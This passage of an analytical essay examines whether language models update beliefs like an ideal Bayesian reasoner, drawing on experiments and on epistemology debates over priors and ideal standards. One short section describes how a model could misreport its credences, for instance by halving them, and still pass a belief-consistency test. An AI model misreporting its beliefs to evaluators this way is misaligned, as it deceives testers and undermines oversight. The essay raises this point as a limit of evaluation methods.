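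Wilder, a co-author of the study, argues in a blog post that it is useful to describe these models as having beliefs, at least in simple tasks like these. He thinks that attributing beliefs always requires some standard of rationality, because sufficiently bizarre beliefs and desires could explain any behaviour. On this view, we can use the ideal reasoner to judge whether a system has beliefs, as well as how good they are. A system whose behaviour was completely disordered would have no beliefs, rather than irrational ones.

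Wilder also asks what the believer would be. It could be the trained model, the model with a particular set of instructions, or the model in a single conversation. Gemini's conflicting forecasts for the 2028 US election came from separate conversations, so they are incoherent if they belong to one believer but not if they belong to two. Yamin and colleagues' method assumes one believer across conversations, because it compares a probability from one conversation with a decision from another.

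### What a model could still hide

Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and still pass. In yes-or-no tasks like theirs, this would be easy, because both conditions depend only on which patients get the same stated probability and which get a higher one. A model could halve every credence before reporting it, stating 45% when its credence was 90%, without changing either result. Its statements would probably be badly calibrated, but the tester couldn't tell whether the model was misreporting well-calibrated credences or honestly reporting badly calibrated ones.

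A model could also pass if it diagnosed illness less often as its stated probability of illness rose. With no assumption about the model's values, the program might find that these decisions make sense for an agent that prefers wrong diagnoses.

A tester can partly close both gaps by telling the model how bad each mistake is. If missing an illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the model should diagnose illness whenever its credence is above 10%. If it regularly diagnoses illness after stating a credence of 7%, its diagnoses are inconsistent with its stated credence. But this conclusion assumes that the model adopted the tester's weighting of the mistakes, and the original method was attractive mainly because it avoided assumptions about values.

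### Same answers, different processes

Even an honest and accurate report of a posterior would reveal little about how the system calculated it. In the coin game, the ideal reasoner's credence depends only on the number of heads and tails so far. One program could update after each toss. Another could count the heads and tails and apply Bayes' rule once at the end. A third could do no inference and look up the answer in a table, which would need only 231 entries to cover every possible count of heads and tails for up to 20 tosses. All three would give the same answers through the 20th toss, but the third would have no answer after the 21st.

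Ordinary training rewards a network for right answers, however it produces them. A network that learns to predict the next item in a sequence receives a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the item that came next. On average, this penalty is lowest when the network's probabilities equal those of an ideal reasoner whose prior matches the mix of tasks in training. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* points out that an ideal predictor could use quite different algorithms on particular tasks, including one that resembles gradient descent, which fits a line to data by repeatedly reducing the error. *Everything Is Prediction* treats the Bayesian and algorithmic descriptions as complementary, since the circuits inside a network are how it approximates the Bayesian answer.

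Experimenters can rule out the lookup table by making the problem too large to memorise. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) calls such tasks "Bayesian wind tunnels", because they test a small network under controlled conditions where the exact posterior is known. In one task, the network has to learn a secret one-to-one matching between 20 inputs and 20 outputs. After it has seen 16 pairs, four outputs remain, and each should get a probability of 25%. The network can't have memorised all the possible matchings, because there are about 2.4 billion billion. A transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with 2.7 million parameters matched the correct level of uncertainty to within 0.003 bits on average, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Different distributions can have the same uncertainty, so the researchers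 also compared the network's full distributions with the correct ones and found them nearly identical.

They then compared the transformer with two other types of network, Mamba and the older LSTM. A transformer can access any earlier item directly, while the other two compress earlier items into a running summary. Besides the matching task, the networks had to track a hidden state that moved at random among five possibilities, and to recall which of many items went with a given cue. The first two columns show the average error in bits.

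| | Secret matching | Moving hidden state | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |

On the matching task alone, the three networks look almost equally Bayesian. The other tasks show that the LSTM's method works only when what it has to learn stays fixed. Mamba and the transformer both do well on the moving state, but they use different internal mechanisms.

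Testing a system on longer sequences than it was trained on can also reveal failures that tests at the training length miss. A transformer tuned for the moving-state task had an error of only 0.000075 bits on sequences of 20 steps, the length used in training. Another version, trained with attention switched off in its top two layers, also did well at 20 steps, with an error of 0.0016 bits. At 50 steps, the full network's error was still only 0.029 bits, but the other version's was 1.79 bits. For comparison, the greatest possible uncertainty about five states is 2.32 bits.

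These small networks show that a transformer can learn to match Bayes' rule very closely, but large language models may not do so. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether models trained on ordinary text develop similar internal structures. In a follow-up, Dalal and colleagues gave five large language models a similar task. The models' probabilities moved in the right direction as evidence arrived, but they were far less accurate than a small network trained for the task. The best of the five, GPT-4o, which is now an old model, had an error of 0.60 bits, about 55 times that of the small network.

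### Bayesian teaching

A developer can also train a language model to imitate an ideal reasoner. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) call this Bayesian teaching. In their task, an assistant recommends one of three flights in each of five rounds, and learns after each round which flight the user preferred. The flights differ in price, duration, departure time and number of stops, and the assistant has to infer how much the user cares about each of these features. The researchers trained one copy of a model on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, including its wrong ones, and another copy on the users' choices.

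*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* replicates their main result that the first copy agrees with the ideal assistant more often than the second (84% against 69%). The second copy learned from the right answers, which are the user's choices, but in an early round these often depend on preferences that the assistant has had no chance to learn, whereas the ideal recommendation is always the best guess from the evidence so far. The comparison also favours the first copy because it measures agreement with the assistant that copy was trained to imitate.

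To find out whether the models are internally Bayesian, the study distinguishes a model's beliefs about the user's preferences, its policy (the probabilities it gives to the three flights), and its choice of flight. Different beliefs can produce the same policy, and different policies can produce the same choice, so a correct choice reveals little about the model's policy or beliefs.

The probabilities the models gave each option were a better guide to their reasoning than their choices alone. When the Bayesian-taught model chose wrongly, it gave an average probability of 52% to the ideal assistant's second choice and 17% to its third. The other trained model's figures were 48% and 26%, so its mistakes were less sensible.

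The researchers then used probes to estimate the models' beliefs about the user. Probes can mislead because whoever trains one must supply the answers it should look for, which, as Yamin and colleagues warn, brings in information from outside the model. The original, untrained model was a useful control. The probes found almost nothing in it, but they recovered beliefs close to the ideal assistant's from the middle layers of both trained models, more accurately in the Bayesian-taught one.

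A belief that a probe can read may still play no part in the decision. The researchers edited the activations to insert a different belief about the user, then checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same otherwise. The Bayesian-taught model responded correctly 77% of the time and the other trained model 52%, close to chance. Inserting random activations of the same size had almost no effect. In the upper layers, probes could still read the belief, but editing it no longer changed the recommendation, so the model was apparently not using the belief stored there.

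Swapping the two models' beliefs helps explain the difference between them. The other model's score on the editing test rose from 52% to 61% when it was given the Bayesian-taught model's beliefs, still well below the 77% that the Bayesian-taught model scored with its own beliefs. The Bayesian-taught model's score fell to 61% when it was given the other model's beliefs. Bayesian teaching had therefore improved both the beliefs and how the model used them.

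The study offers some evidence about which procedure the model follows. When the researchers restricted the flow of information so that the Bayesian-taught model could only update step by step, like the first coin program, its agreement with the ideal assistant fell from 84% to 56%. When it could only gather all the evidence at once, like the second program, agreement fell to 68%. The model seems closer to the second program, but neither describes it fully. The researchers conclude that Bayesian teaching gives a model usable beliefs without making it a complete Bayesian decision maker.

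### Choices that may not exist

In the flight task, the researchers found a belief inside the model that partly explained its answers. But models sometimes answer consistently without a stable internal state. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models secretly choose one of ten numbers or objects and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each answer, they copied the conversation and asked in the copy which item the model had chosen, so that its reply couldn't influence later turns of the game.

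GPT-4o's reported choice changed in 43% of turns in the number game and 23% in the object game, but its answers to the yes-or-no questions never contradicted each other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported a different number on every turn, and its yes-or-no answers never contradicted each other either. Reasoning didn't reliably help. With it, DeepSeek-V3.1 contradicted itself in 29% of number games instead of 81%, but its reported choice changed 54% of the time instead of 38%. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

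Training also affected answers and choices separately. Luo and colleagues trained a version of Qwen-2.5-14B to keep its probabilities for the ten numbers close to their starting values. Its reported choice then changed in 14% of turns instead of 37%, but it still contradicted itself in every game. Training instead on reported choices from games without contradictions reduced the share of games with contradictions to 14%, but the reported choice changed almost as often as before.

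Luo and colleagues describe the changes as drift in the model's internal beliefs. But the model may never have chosen an item. It could have answered each question to fit its previous answers, and picked an item only when the copy had to name one. Asking for the item would then have created the choice. Asking for a probability might likewise create a credence the model didn't already have, which would explain why a model can give a precise credence in one conversation and a different one in the next.

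### What Bayes' rule leaves out

Wu (2026) argues in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* that even if a model's answers, decisions and internal activations all agreed with Bayes' rule, this wouldn't explain how the model came to understand the hypotheses. Wu draws on David Hume's account of how people acquire the idea of a cause. A simpler example comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Someone looking at a piece of cloth by candlelight may become more confident that it is green and less confident that it is blue. A rule for updating describes that change, but it doesn't explain how the person learned what green and blue are.

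The experiments above leave the same gap. In the flight task, the researchers decided that preferences concern four features of a flight and limited the strength of each preference to five values. The models learned to distribute probability over these possibilities, but not why travellers might care about price or departure time. Any understanding they had of that came from their earlier training on text. Wu notes that a model trained only on text gets its evidence about the outside world through other people's reports. Some Bayesian models also learn new concepts, but they use machinery beyond Bayes' rule to do so.

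Wu also distinguishes believing a hypothesis from reasoning about it under a supposition. Someone can work out who the murderer is in a detective story without believing that anyone has died. Likewise, Gemma-4-31B could calculate the right posterior for the invented protein Xylocorein without believing that Xylocorein exists.

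## Which ideal reasoner should be the standard?

An ideal reasoner's beliefs depend on its prior, its evidence and the hypotheses it considers, so there is no single ideal reasoner to use as the standard. If a tester changes any of these, an answer that was rated good can be rated bad.

In the coin game, an ideal reasoner that starts at even odds gives the biased coin 0.80 after three heads. But most real coins are fair. If the reasoner starts with a credence of only 0.01 in the biased coin, then

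posterior = (0.01 × 0.512) ÷ (0.01 × 0.512 + 0.99 × 0.125) = 0.00512 ÷ 0.12887 = 0.04

A system that answers 0.80 is right by the first reasoner's standard but off by 0.76 by the second's. Both reasoners give the tosses the same weight as evidence, since for each of them three heads multiply the odds of bias by 0.512 ÷ 0.125, or about 4.1.

Changing the hypotheses or the evidence also changes the answer.

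| What the reasoner assumes | Credence in the 80% coin after three heads |
|---|---|
| The coin is fair or lands heads 80% of the time, with equal probability | 0.80 |
| The same two coins, but only one in a hundred is biased | 0.04 |
| The coin might also have two heads, and all three kinds are equally likely | 0.31 |
| Even odds, but the experimenter kept tossing until three heads came in a row, and reported only those | 0.50 |

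When the two-headed coin is on the list, seeing three heads lowers the credence in the 80% coin from 0.33 to 0.31, because the two-headed coin is more likely to produce that result. The report in the last row is uninformative because either coin would eventually have produced three heads in a row.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, built a test around missing hypotheses. A learner sees inputs numbered 1 to 16, each with a label of 0 or 1, and noise flips 8% of the labels. The familiar rules are thresholds, where every input at or above some number has the label 1. In one example, a threshold at 4 fits everything except two labels at input 15, and input 16 has not appeared yet. A reasoner limited to threshold rules treats the two odd labels as noise and predicts a 1 at input 16. A reasoner that also considers intervals, where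 the labels return to 0 after some point, gives an interval a probability of 0.71 and an isolated exception at input 15 a probability of 0.21, so it leans towards a 0 at input 16. Both reasoners follow Bayes' rule, so whether a prediction of 1 counts as a mistake depends on which reasoner is the standard.

### What does a raise mean?

In poker, the ideal posterior also depends on how the tester thinks the opponent plays. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 beliefs about hands from Llama-3.1-70B, now an old model, in a two-player game. They compared these beliefs with two posteriors, one based only on the cards and one that also used the opponent's actions. The model's beliefs were closer to the card-only posterior, but only by 0.014 on the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1.

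A reasoner can learn from an opponent's raise only if it knows how often that opponent raises with strong and weak hands. Suppose one hand in three is strong. A cautious opponent raises with 80% of strong hands and 10% of weak ones, so a raise increases the probability of a strong hand from 0.33 to 0.80. A frequent bluffer raises with 80% of strong hands and 60% of weak ones, so a raise increases it only to 0.40. A model that answers 0.35 is nearly right if the opponent is the bluffer, but seems to have ignored the raise if the opponent is the cautious player.

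*Bayes' Bluff* (2012), on modelling poker opponents, makes the general point that performance depends on the prior over the opponent's strategies. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a negotiation test, avoids this problem by using a simulated counterpart that follows a known rule, so an exact posterior can be computed. Even then, a difference between the model and the reference is clearly an error only if both had the same information about the counterpart.

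Llama's estimates could therefore be close to the card-only posterior because it ignored the bets, or because it expected a lot of bluffing. The other results make the second explanation less likely. A player who expected bluffs should make small updates, but Llama's were three to six times too large, and their size had almost no relationship to the size of the correct ones (a correlation of about 0.06). Llama also gave the worst hands a probability of 17%, compared with 66% in the reference. To get from 66% to 17%, it would have to treat the play it had seen as more than nine times as likely with a better hand.

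### When the source changes

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found a case in which a language model seemed to do better than an ideal observer. They gave Llama-3.2-1B a list of 1,000 random numbers with an average of 300 and a standard deviation of 100. The average then jumped to 700. They read the model's prediction for the next number from its token probabilities. The centre of the prediction moved quickly to the new average, but its spread widened after the jump and took about 300 tokens to return to normal.

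The ideal observer in the study had to learn the average and the spread, but it assumed that neither ever changes. It therefore gave old and new numbers equal weight. After n new numbers, its prediction is centred on

(300 × 1,000 + 700 × n) ÷ (1,000 + n)

The observer's estimate is only 336 after 100 new numbers. After 1,000 it is 500, two standard deviations from both true averages. The observer would need 39,000 new numbers to get within 10 of 700. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't match an ideal Bayesian observer "under standard assumptions", but those assumptions were false here.

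To test whether an observer that expected change would behave like the model, suppose an observer knows that the spread is 100 and gives each new number a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming from a new source, whose average could be anything from 0 to 999. The next number is 700. The old source would produce a 700 about 1.3 times in a million. A new source has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing and would then produce a 700 about once in a thousand times, so the combined chance is about one in a million. The observer's credence that the source has changed is therefore 1 ÷ (1 + 1.3), or about 0.43. If the following number is also 700, that credence rises above 0.999.

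This observer moves to the new average almost immediately, as Llama did. Its predictions also widen briefly while it is unsure which source it is watching, but they narrow much sooner than Llama's. After ten new numbers, the remaining uncertainty about the average adds only about 5% to the spread of its predictions. An observer that also had to learn the source's spread would take longer, though a few dozen numbers should give it a good estimate. So expecting change explains Llama's fast shift in the average but probably not its slow return to the right spread.

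In another experiment, Sarfati and colleagues switched the source back and forth over ten blocks of 1,000 numbers, and Llama adapted faster with each switch. An observer that assumed an unchanging source would adapt more slowly each time, because it would have more old numbers to outweigh. Llama's behaviour is closer to that of the ideal observer described in *Evidence accumulation and change rate inference in dynamic environments* (Radillo, Veliz-Cuba and colleagues, 2016), which learns how often its surroundings change and discounts old evidence accordingly.

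Language models also do well when the reference observer accounts for changes in the source. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested open models on 234 artificial sources that move at random between hidden states. The models had to learn the pattern from the sequence, yet their accuracy approached that of a reference given each source's true probabilities. They came close most reliably when the source was fairly predictable and long-past states had little influence on the present one. A follow-up, *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), found that 12 models also approached the reference's accuracy, but no single known algorithm matched their predictions on every source.

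### Can the right prior excuse anything?

Nothing in the experiment justifies giving the observer that expects change a 1 in 1,000 chance of a switch, so someone defending the model could pick whichever rate fits best.

Psychologists have had this argument about people. Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, complained that many Bayesian models of the mind make assumptions about the environment that nobody has checked by measurement. Bowers and Davis (2012) called such explanations "just-so stories". They argued that researchers can adjust priors, likelihoods and the penalties for errors until almost any behaviour looks optimal, and that simpler non-Bayesian theories usually predict the data just as well.

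The coin game shows how serious the objection is. After three heads, every answer strictly between 0 and 1 is the correct posterior for some prior. An answer of 0.30, for example, fits a prior of about 0.09. If a tester asked for only one credence and could choose the prior afterwards, any answer in that range would pass.

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) replied that Bayesian modelling is a framework, not a claim that people are optimal, and that researchers test the particular models they build with it. This defence is reasonable as long as those models can be shown to be wrong, which is possible when the same prior has to explain several answers. A system that gives a probability of 0.04 after three heads must have started near 0.01, so it should give only 0.06 after a fourth. If it gives 0.50 instead, no prior fits both answers. Researchers can also measure the prior separately,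 or fit it on one task and use it to predict behaviour on another.

A good second task for Llama would be a sequence with isolated outliers. *Surprise Reduction and Nullification in Bayesian and Inverse Bayesian Inference* (2026) describes an experiment by Nassar and colleagues in which participants predicted the next value in a sequence. They learned more from surprising values when the source could change, and less when those values were only outliers. An observer with a fixed expectation of lasting change would at first mistake the outliers for lasting changes. If Llama made different mistakes, that observer would be a poor model of it.

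The same caution applies to the coin-flip study by Gupta and colleagues, who fitted a separate forgetting rate to each model. The rates varied so much that "Bayesian with some forgetting" covers very different behaviour. The claim would be much stronger if a model's fitted rate also predicted its answers on a new task.

### One rational credence or several?

The tester would have no freedom to choose a prior if only one were rational. In philosophy, uniqueness is the view that a body of evidence always supports exactly one rational credence, while permissivism holds that evidence sometimes allows more than one.

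In *Belief and Evidence* (Schultheis, 2018), two jurors study the same evidence separately. Matt becomes confident that the defendant is innocent, and Abby that he is guilty. One of them must be wrong about the facts, but permissivists say both may be rational. Matt may prefer simple explanations, while Abby prefers complex ones that explain more, and both preferences seem reasonable. This is probably the best argument for permissivism, because uniqueness requires an exact answer to how much simplicity should count. It also requires one correct starting credence that a stranger's coin is biased, perhaps 0.01 and not 0.02, and nobody has a convincing way to find it. *Permission to Believe* (Schoenfield, 2014) adds that permissivism can ease the worry that we hold many of our beliefs only because of where we grew up or went to school.

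*Nothing on my mind* (2019) summarises Roger White's argument for uniqueness, which is that permissivism makes belief arbitrary. If Matt and Abby hold different views and both are rational, Matt could take a pill that switched him to Abby's view and be no less rational. Permissivists can reply that Matt has no reason to take the pill, since by his own standards Abby's view is less likely to be true.

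Schultheis offers an argument that doesn't depend on pills. Suppose the evidence permits any credence in guilt from 0.3 to 0.7. Matt can't tell exactly where this range ends, so he should think the lower limit might be 0.2 or 0.4. He therefore can't be sure that a credence of 0.3 is rational, but he can be sure that 0.5 is. Schultheis argues that it is irrational to hold a credence that might be irrational when a safer one is available. So 0.3 isn't permitted, which contradicts the starting assumption. The same reasoning works against the edge of any other range.

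The argument works only for ranges of moderate width. If the range is very narrow, Matt can't be sure that any particular credence falls inside it. If every coherent prior is rational, the range runs from 0 to 1, so Matt knows where its edges are. Schultheis notes that many people find this view too permissive, since it allows someone to expect the future to be the opposite of the past. The psychologists' objection is also strongest on this view. The argument also depends on Matt being unable to find the edges. An ideal reasoner might be able to find them, so the argument is more convincing as advice to jurors than as a limit on what an ideal reasoner could believe.

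Schoenfield, in *What Is at Stake in the Permissivism Debate?*, suggests that on some views the dispute comes close to being merely verbal. But it makes a practical difference to how an AI system should be scored. If uniqueness is true, the score can be the distance from one number, provided someone can find it. If permissivism is true, the score should be the distance from a range. Suppose any prior for the biased coin from 0.01 to 0.50 is reasonable. After three heads, the permitted credences run from 0.04 to 0.80, so an answer of 0.40 has no error and 0.95 is too high by 0.15.

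Scoring each answer separately would still be too lenient. After four heads, the permitted range is 0.06 to 0.87. A system that gave 0.04 after three heads and 0.70 after four would be inside both ranges, although no single prior produces both answers. A permissivist tester should therefore also check that each new head multiplies the odds of bias by 1.6 (0.8 ÷ 0.5), a factor that doesn't depend on the prior.

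### What counts as a language model's evidence?

Even if uniqueness is true, it requires agreement only between reasoners with the same evidence. A juror's evidence includes what she learned about people before the trial. It is less clear whether a language model's evidence includes its training text or only the prompt.

A tester can count a model's training text as evidence or treat everything the model learned from it as part of its prior. The result is the same either way, because updating on the training text and then on the prompt is equivalent to updating on both together. But the choice affects what the tester can criticise. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, models favoured heads before they had seen any tosses. If the prompt is the only evidence, this preference is just an odd prior, and a permissivist may not object to it. If the training text counts too, the tester can ask whether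 the text supports the preference. Perhaps people write "heads" more often than "tails", but that would be poor evidence about how coins land.

A system can learn a lot from training about what to expect in a prompt. In *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on sequences of 30 data points in which the relationship between input and output changed once, always between the 10th and 20th points. Some networks received no information about when the change would come, but the paper points out that they could learn the possible range from training. Networks that did receive the range came close to the ideal prediction, which averages over every possible time of the change. An ideal reasoner with only the prompt would have to consider a change at any point. By that standard, a network that ruled out a change at the 25th point would be unjustifiably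 confident, even though its training had given it good evidence for ruling that out.

Llama's number predictions raise the same issue. After about 100 numbers, its predictions formed a smooth bell curve, although Sarfati and colleagues note that 100 numbers are too few to reveal that shape. The model evidently had a prior favoring bell curves. A reasoner that had seen only those numbers should be less sure of the shape, but one that had also read a lot of real data could reasonably expect a common shape like the bell curve.

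The main argument against counting training data as evidence is that the model can't consult it. Most of the text survives only through its effects on the model's weights. But people also forget where they learned most of what they know, and we don't usually say that they have lost all their evidence. A stronger practical objection is that nobody can calculate what an ideal reasoner would conclude from trillions of words.

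The best choice depends on the purpose of the test. To measure updating, the experimenter can make the training data irrelevant, as Filbry and colleagues did with their invented proteins. But it would be strange to judge an election forecast without considering what the model has read about politics. Even a believer in uniqueness should accept that models trained on different text may rationally disagree about the same prompt.

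### Evidence an ideal reasoner can't have

The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that it can be impossible to give the ideal reasoner exactly the same evidence as the system, so a tester may not be able to settle all this that way. Eder's *Evidential Probabilities and Credences* reconstructs his argument, which starts from a logical truth, L, so complicated that probably nobody is confident of it on our evidence.

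Suppose L is a logical truth, and our evidence strongly supports "nobody is confident of L". An ideal reasoner with our evidence should give that statement a high credence. It should be equally confident of "L is true, and nobody is confident of L", because adding a logical truth to a statement doesn't change its probability. But anyone confident of this longer statement is confident of L, which makes the statement false. An ideal reasoner would be confident of L and would know that it was, so its evidence about who believes L would differ from ours. Therefore, no ideal reasoner could have our evidence.

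Williamson concludes that the support that evidence gives a claim is something more like the claim's intrinsic plausibility than the credence of any imagined agent. Eder replies that this support can still be the credence one *ought* to have on that evidence, whether or not a perfect agent could be in that position. For most benchmarks, either view works. The 0.80 for the biased coin comes from a formula and would be the same even if no ideal agent could exist. The disagreement matters in practice when the question is about the reasoner itself.

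*Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?* (Christensen 2007) describes a case in which you have proved a theorem and checked the proof several times. A trusted colleague then tells you that someone has drugged your coffee. The drug makes 99% of people prone to reasoning errors, and the only effect they notice is sweaty palms. Your palms are sweaty. You should clearly become less confident in the theorem, even if you are in the immune 1% and your proof is correct. If half of the "theorems" that drugged people prove are false, your credence should be about 0.5.

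The standard ideal reasoner can't respond in this way, because its credence in every logical truth is 1 and conditionalisation can never lower a credence of 1. Christensen argues that even an ideal reasoner couldn't be certain it was immune to mistakes, since a perfect record doesn't prove that the next step will be correct. On this view, a reasoner with limited evidence can't simultaneously respect logic fully, follow its evidence about its own abilities, and keep its other beliefs in line with that evidence.

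Christensen still thinks that coherence is an ideal, but one that a reasoner must sometimes balance against others, as scientists balance simplicity against fit with the data. Coherent imaginary agents remain useful for studying how logic should constrain belief, but copying everything about them is a mistake because some of their beliefs are only "side-effects of the idealization".

A language model shouldn't copy an ideal reasoner's certainty about mathematics. Logic determines whether the model's answer to an arithmetic problem is right, so an ideal reasoner would give that answer a credence of 1 or 0. But a model that gets 70% of such problems right, and can't tell which ones, should report 70% confidence in each answer. If it were certain of every answer, it would be overconfident by 30 percentage points.

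Asking what an ideal outsider would think of the model's answer doesn't help, because the outsider could solve the problem and would know whether the answer was right. The tester would have to hide the problem and show the outsider only the model's record on similar ones. The outsider would then arrive at the sensible figure of 70%, but that figure doesn't reflect how well the model reasoned this time. Christensen imagines two people who have equally good reasons to trust themselves and become confident of the same conclusion, one by flawless reasoning and the other by a series of blunders. Their records would justify the same confidence, but the person who reasoned well has the more rational belief.

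## Should a limited system be held to an unlimited reasoner's standard?

An unlimited reasoner's answers are a good standard for measuring a limited system's errors, but they are often a bad guide to how the system should reason. A system that copies the ideal in only one respect can move further from the truth. Standards that allow for limits avoid this problem, but someone first has to decide which limits to allow for.

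### A distant digit of pi

No computer could calculate the decimal digit of pi in position 10¹⁰⁰ with any known method, so a sensible person would give a credence of about 0.1 to the statement that it is a 7. An ideal reasoner's credence would have to be 1 or 0 to be coherent, because the definition of pi settles every digit and so makes the statement true in every possibility or false in every possibility.

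An ideal reasoner must be certain of every logical truth, however long the proof, a requirement philosophers call logical omniscience. The requirement extends to ordinary arithmetic, so a model that sensibly reports 70% confidence in each answer is incoherent, even if it is well calibrated.

In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2020), the philosopher Julia Staffel considers two students who meet an unfamiliar tautology, a statement whose logical form guarantees that it is true. The first gives it a credence of 0.5 and the second a credence of 1. Many people would call the first student rational and the second irrational. As Jackson explains in *Settling the Unsettled*, Staffel suggests that each is rational in a different sense. The evidence supports a credence of 1, which the second student has without a good basis, while the first has a good basis for 0.5. Jackson doubts that a student's evidence fully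 supports every tautology, including those the student could never work out.

A benchmark with one question would favour the certain student. A longer one could mix tautologies with false statements that look like them. If half the statements were false, a student who was certain that all of them were true would have a Brier score of 0.5, while one who always gave a probability of 0.5 would get a better score of 0.25.

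### What we hold fixed when we say "ought"

Carr's *Why Ideal Epistemology?* (2022) defends the study of ideal reasoners against three objections. The first is that it changes the subject, because we ordinarily call many people rational, and by the ideal standard nobody is. The second is that people can't be obliged to do what they can't do. The third is that the ideal is pointless, because a standard that everybody fails doesn't separate a careful reasoner from a conspiracy theorist.

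Carr's defence relies on a theory from linguistics about the word "ought". On this theory, a claim about what someone ought to do depends on the circumstances the speaker holds fixed and on a ranking of possibilities from better to worse. The person ought to do what they do in the best possibilities those circumstances allow.

Suppose Kerry's library books are due at 6:00, but it is now 5:40 and she is an hour away. It is true that she ought to return them by 6:00, but she can't, so it is also true that she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both claims use the library's ranking, and they don't conflict because only the second takes her location as fixed.

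Carr treats belief in the same way. A reasoner ought to update by conditionalisation and never forget evidence, but one who has forgotten some ought to have credences that fit what remains. Ideal and non-ideal epistemology therefore rank belief states in the same way, and differ only in whether they hold the reasoner's mental limits fixed. Carr uses this point to answer the charge of changing the subject.

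It also weakens the principle that "ought" implies "can", because "can" depends on the same choice of circumstances. Carr's example is somatoparaphrenia, a delusion in which people believe that one of their limbs belongs to somebody else. In one sense they can't believe otherwise, yet we still think they ought to. In reply to the charge of pointlessness, the ranking of belief states can extend to people who have already fallen short of the ideal, just as the library has rules for people with overdue books.

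The account suits AI tests well. In the invented-protein test, Gemma-4-31B gave 0.643 when it had to answer immediately and 0.967 after reasoning. The second answer is better on any sensible ranking, but whether the first was irrational depends on whether the tester treats the demand for an immediate answer as fixed.

### Is only the ideal free of convention?

The economist Amartya Sen made a similar complaint about ideal theories of justice. A hiker can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing which mountain is the tallest in the world, and by the same reasoning a limited reasoner may have no reason to care about the top of the ranking. Carr replies that only the top is normatively robust, meaning that it doesn't depend on convention or on a choice of context where no option is privileged.

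Carr starts from the view, which draws on work by Sinan Dogramaci, that we call people rational or irrational to encourage reliable habits of thought, so that we can trust each other's reports. This works only if people share their rules of reasoning, and many sets of rules are equally good. One person may need to see 23 quokkas with black noses before reaching 80% confidence that all quokkas have them, while another needs only 19. Neither is clearly wrong, but a community has to settle on one set of rules.

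Limited reasoners also can't use every valid rule of inference. Dogramaci imagines a mathematician, Fictional Lagrange, who goes straight from the axioms of arithmetic to the theorem that every whole number is a sum of four squares. The inference can never lead from truth to falsehood, but we would call it a lucky guess. Convention can therefore forbid an inference that the ideal allows. Groups also find it hard to agree on complicated rules, so their shared rules will be simpler than some members could manage.

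Carr thinks our choice of which limits to excuse is arbitrary too. We excuse a poor memory and slow calculation but not prejudice or an inflated view of one's own driving. Yet most of these failings are nearly universal, and people can reduce most of them with effort. We also make no exception for a conspiracy theorist who can't do better, although in ethics we adjust our demands to what each person can do. A standard based on an unlimited reasoner avoids these choices, because such a reasoner can use every valid rule and has no limits to excuse.

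The argument is much stronger for deduction than for learning from evidence. The tie between the two quokka watchers would remain even if both had unlimited memory and computing power. Carr concedes in a footnote that if only one set of standards is permissible, convention may determine which one, in which case some theories of the ideal prior would partly belong to non-ideal epistemology. In the coin game, too, even an ideal reasoner's answer depends on its prior.

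Setting a limit by convention is also less of a defect in a test than in a theory of rationality. An exam's time limit is a convention, but the marks are still informative if every candidate has the same limit. Similarly, a benchmark can compare models fairly by allowing each one 1,000 tokens of reasoning. But if a model fails and would have passed with 2,000 tokens, its failure depends on the limit the tester chose.

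Daoust (2026), in *Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals*, replies to Carr that idealised epistemology can't supply robust norms on its own, because someone has to check that its central results also hold in other contexts. Daoust adds that capturing the fundamental nature of epistemic norms requires the kind of frameworks non-ideal epistemology provides. In the first claim, Daoust seems to use "robust" more as a scientist would, for a result that survives a change in the model's assumptions. Coherence is a good result to check this way.

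### Getting closer to coherence

The ideal could still guide limited reasoners if getting closer to it always helped. Staffel's book defends the view that rationality comes in degrees and that more rational thinkers get more of its benefits. Staffel thinks becoming more rational is less like competing for a dream job, where coming second is worth nothing, than like learning a language, where every step towards fluency is useful.

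Suppose a system has a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A. If A is true, its credence in A is off by 0.4 and its credence in not-A is off by 0.6, so its total squared error is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. The error is the same if A is false. The table compares some ways of reducing the incoherence.

| Credences in A and not-A | Coherent? | Squared error if A is true | Squared error if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|
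| 0.60 and 0.60 | No | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.55 and 0.55 | No | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | Yes | 0.32 | 0.72 |

Moving to 0.5 and 0.5, or even halfway there, reduces the error whatever the truth is. Staffel and Glauber De Bona proved more generally that moving in a straight line towards the nearest coherent credences always improves accuracy, provided that the measure of distance matches the measure of accuracy. They also showed that some ways of approaching coherence both improve accuracy and reduce the guaranteed loss from a Dutch book.

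Moving to 0.6 and 0.4 also makes the system coherent, but it raises the error from 0.52 to 0.72 if A is false. If A has probability p, the expected error after this move is 0.72 − 0.4p, which is below 0.52 only when p is above one half. Becoming coherent therefore does not always reduce the error, and the move that reduces it whether or not A is true does so by only 0.02.

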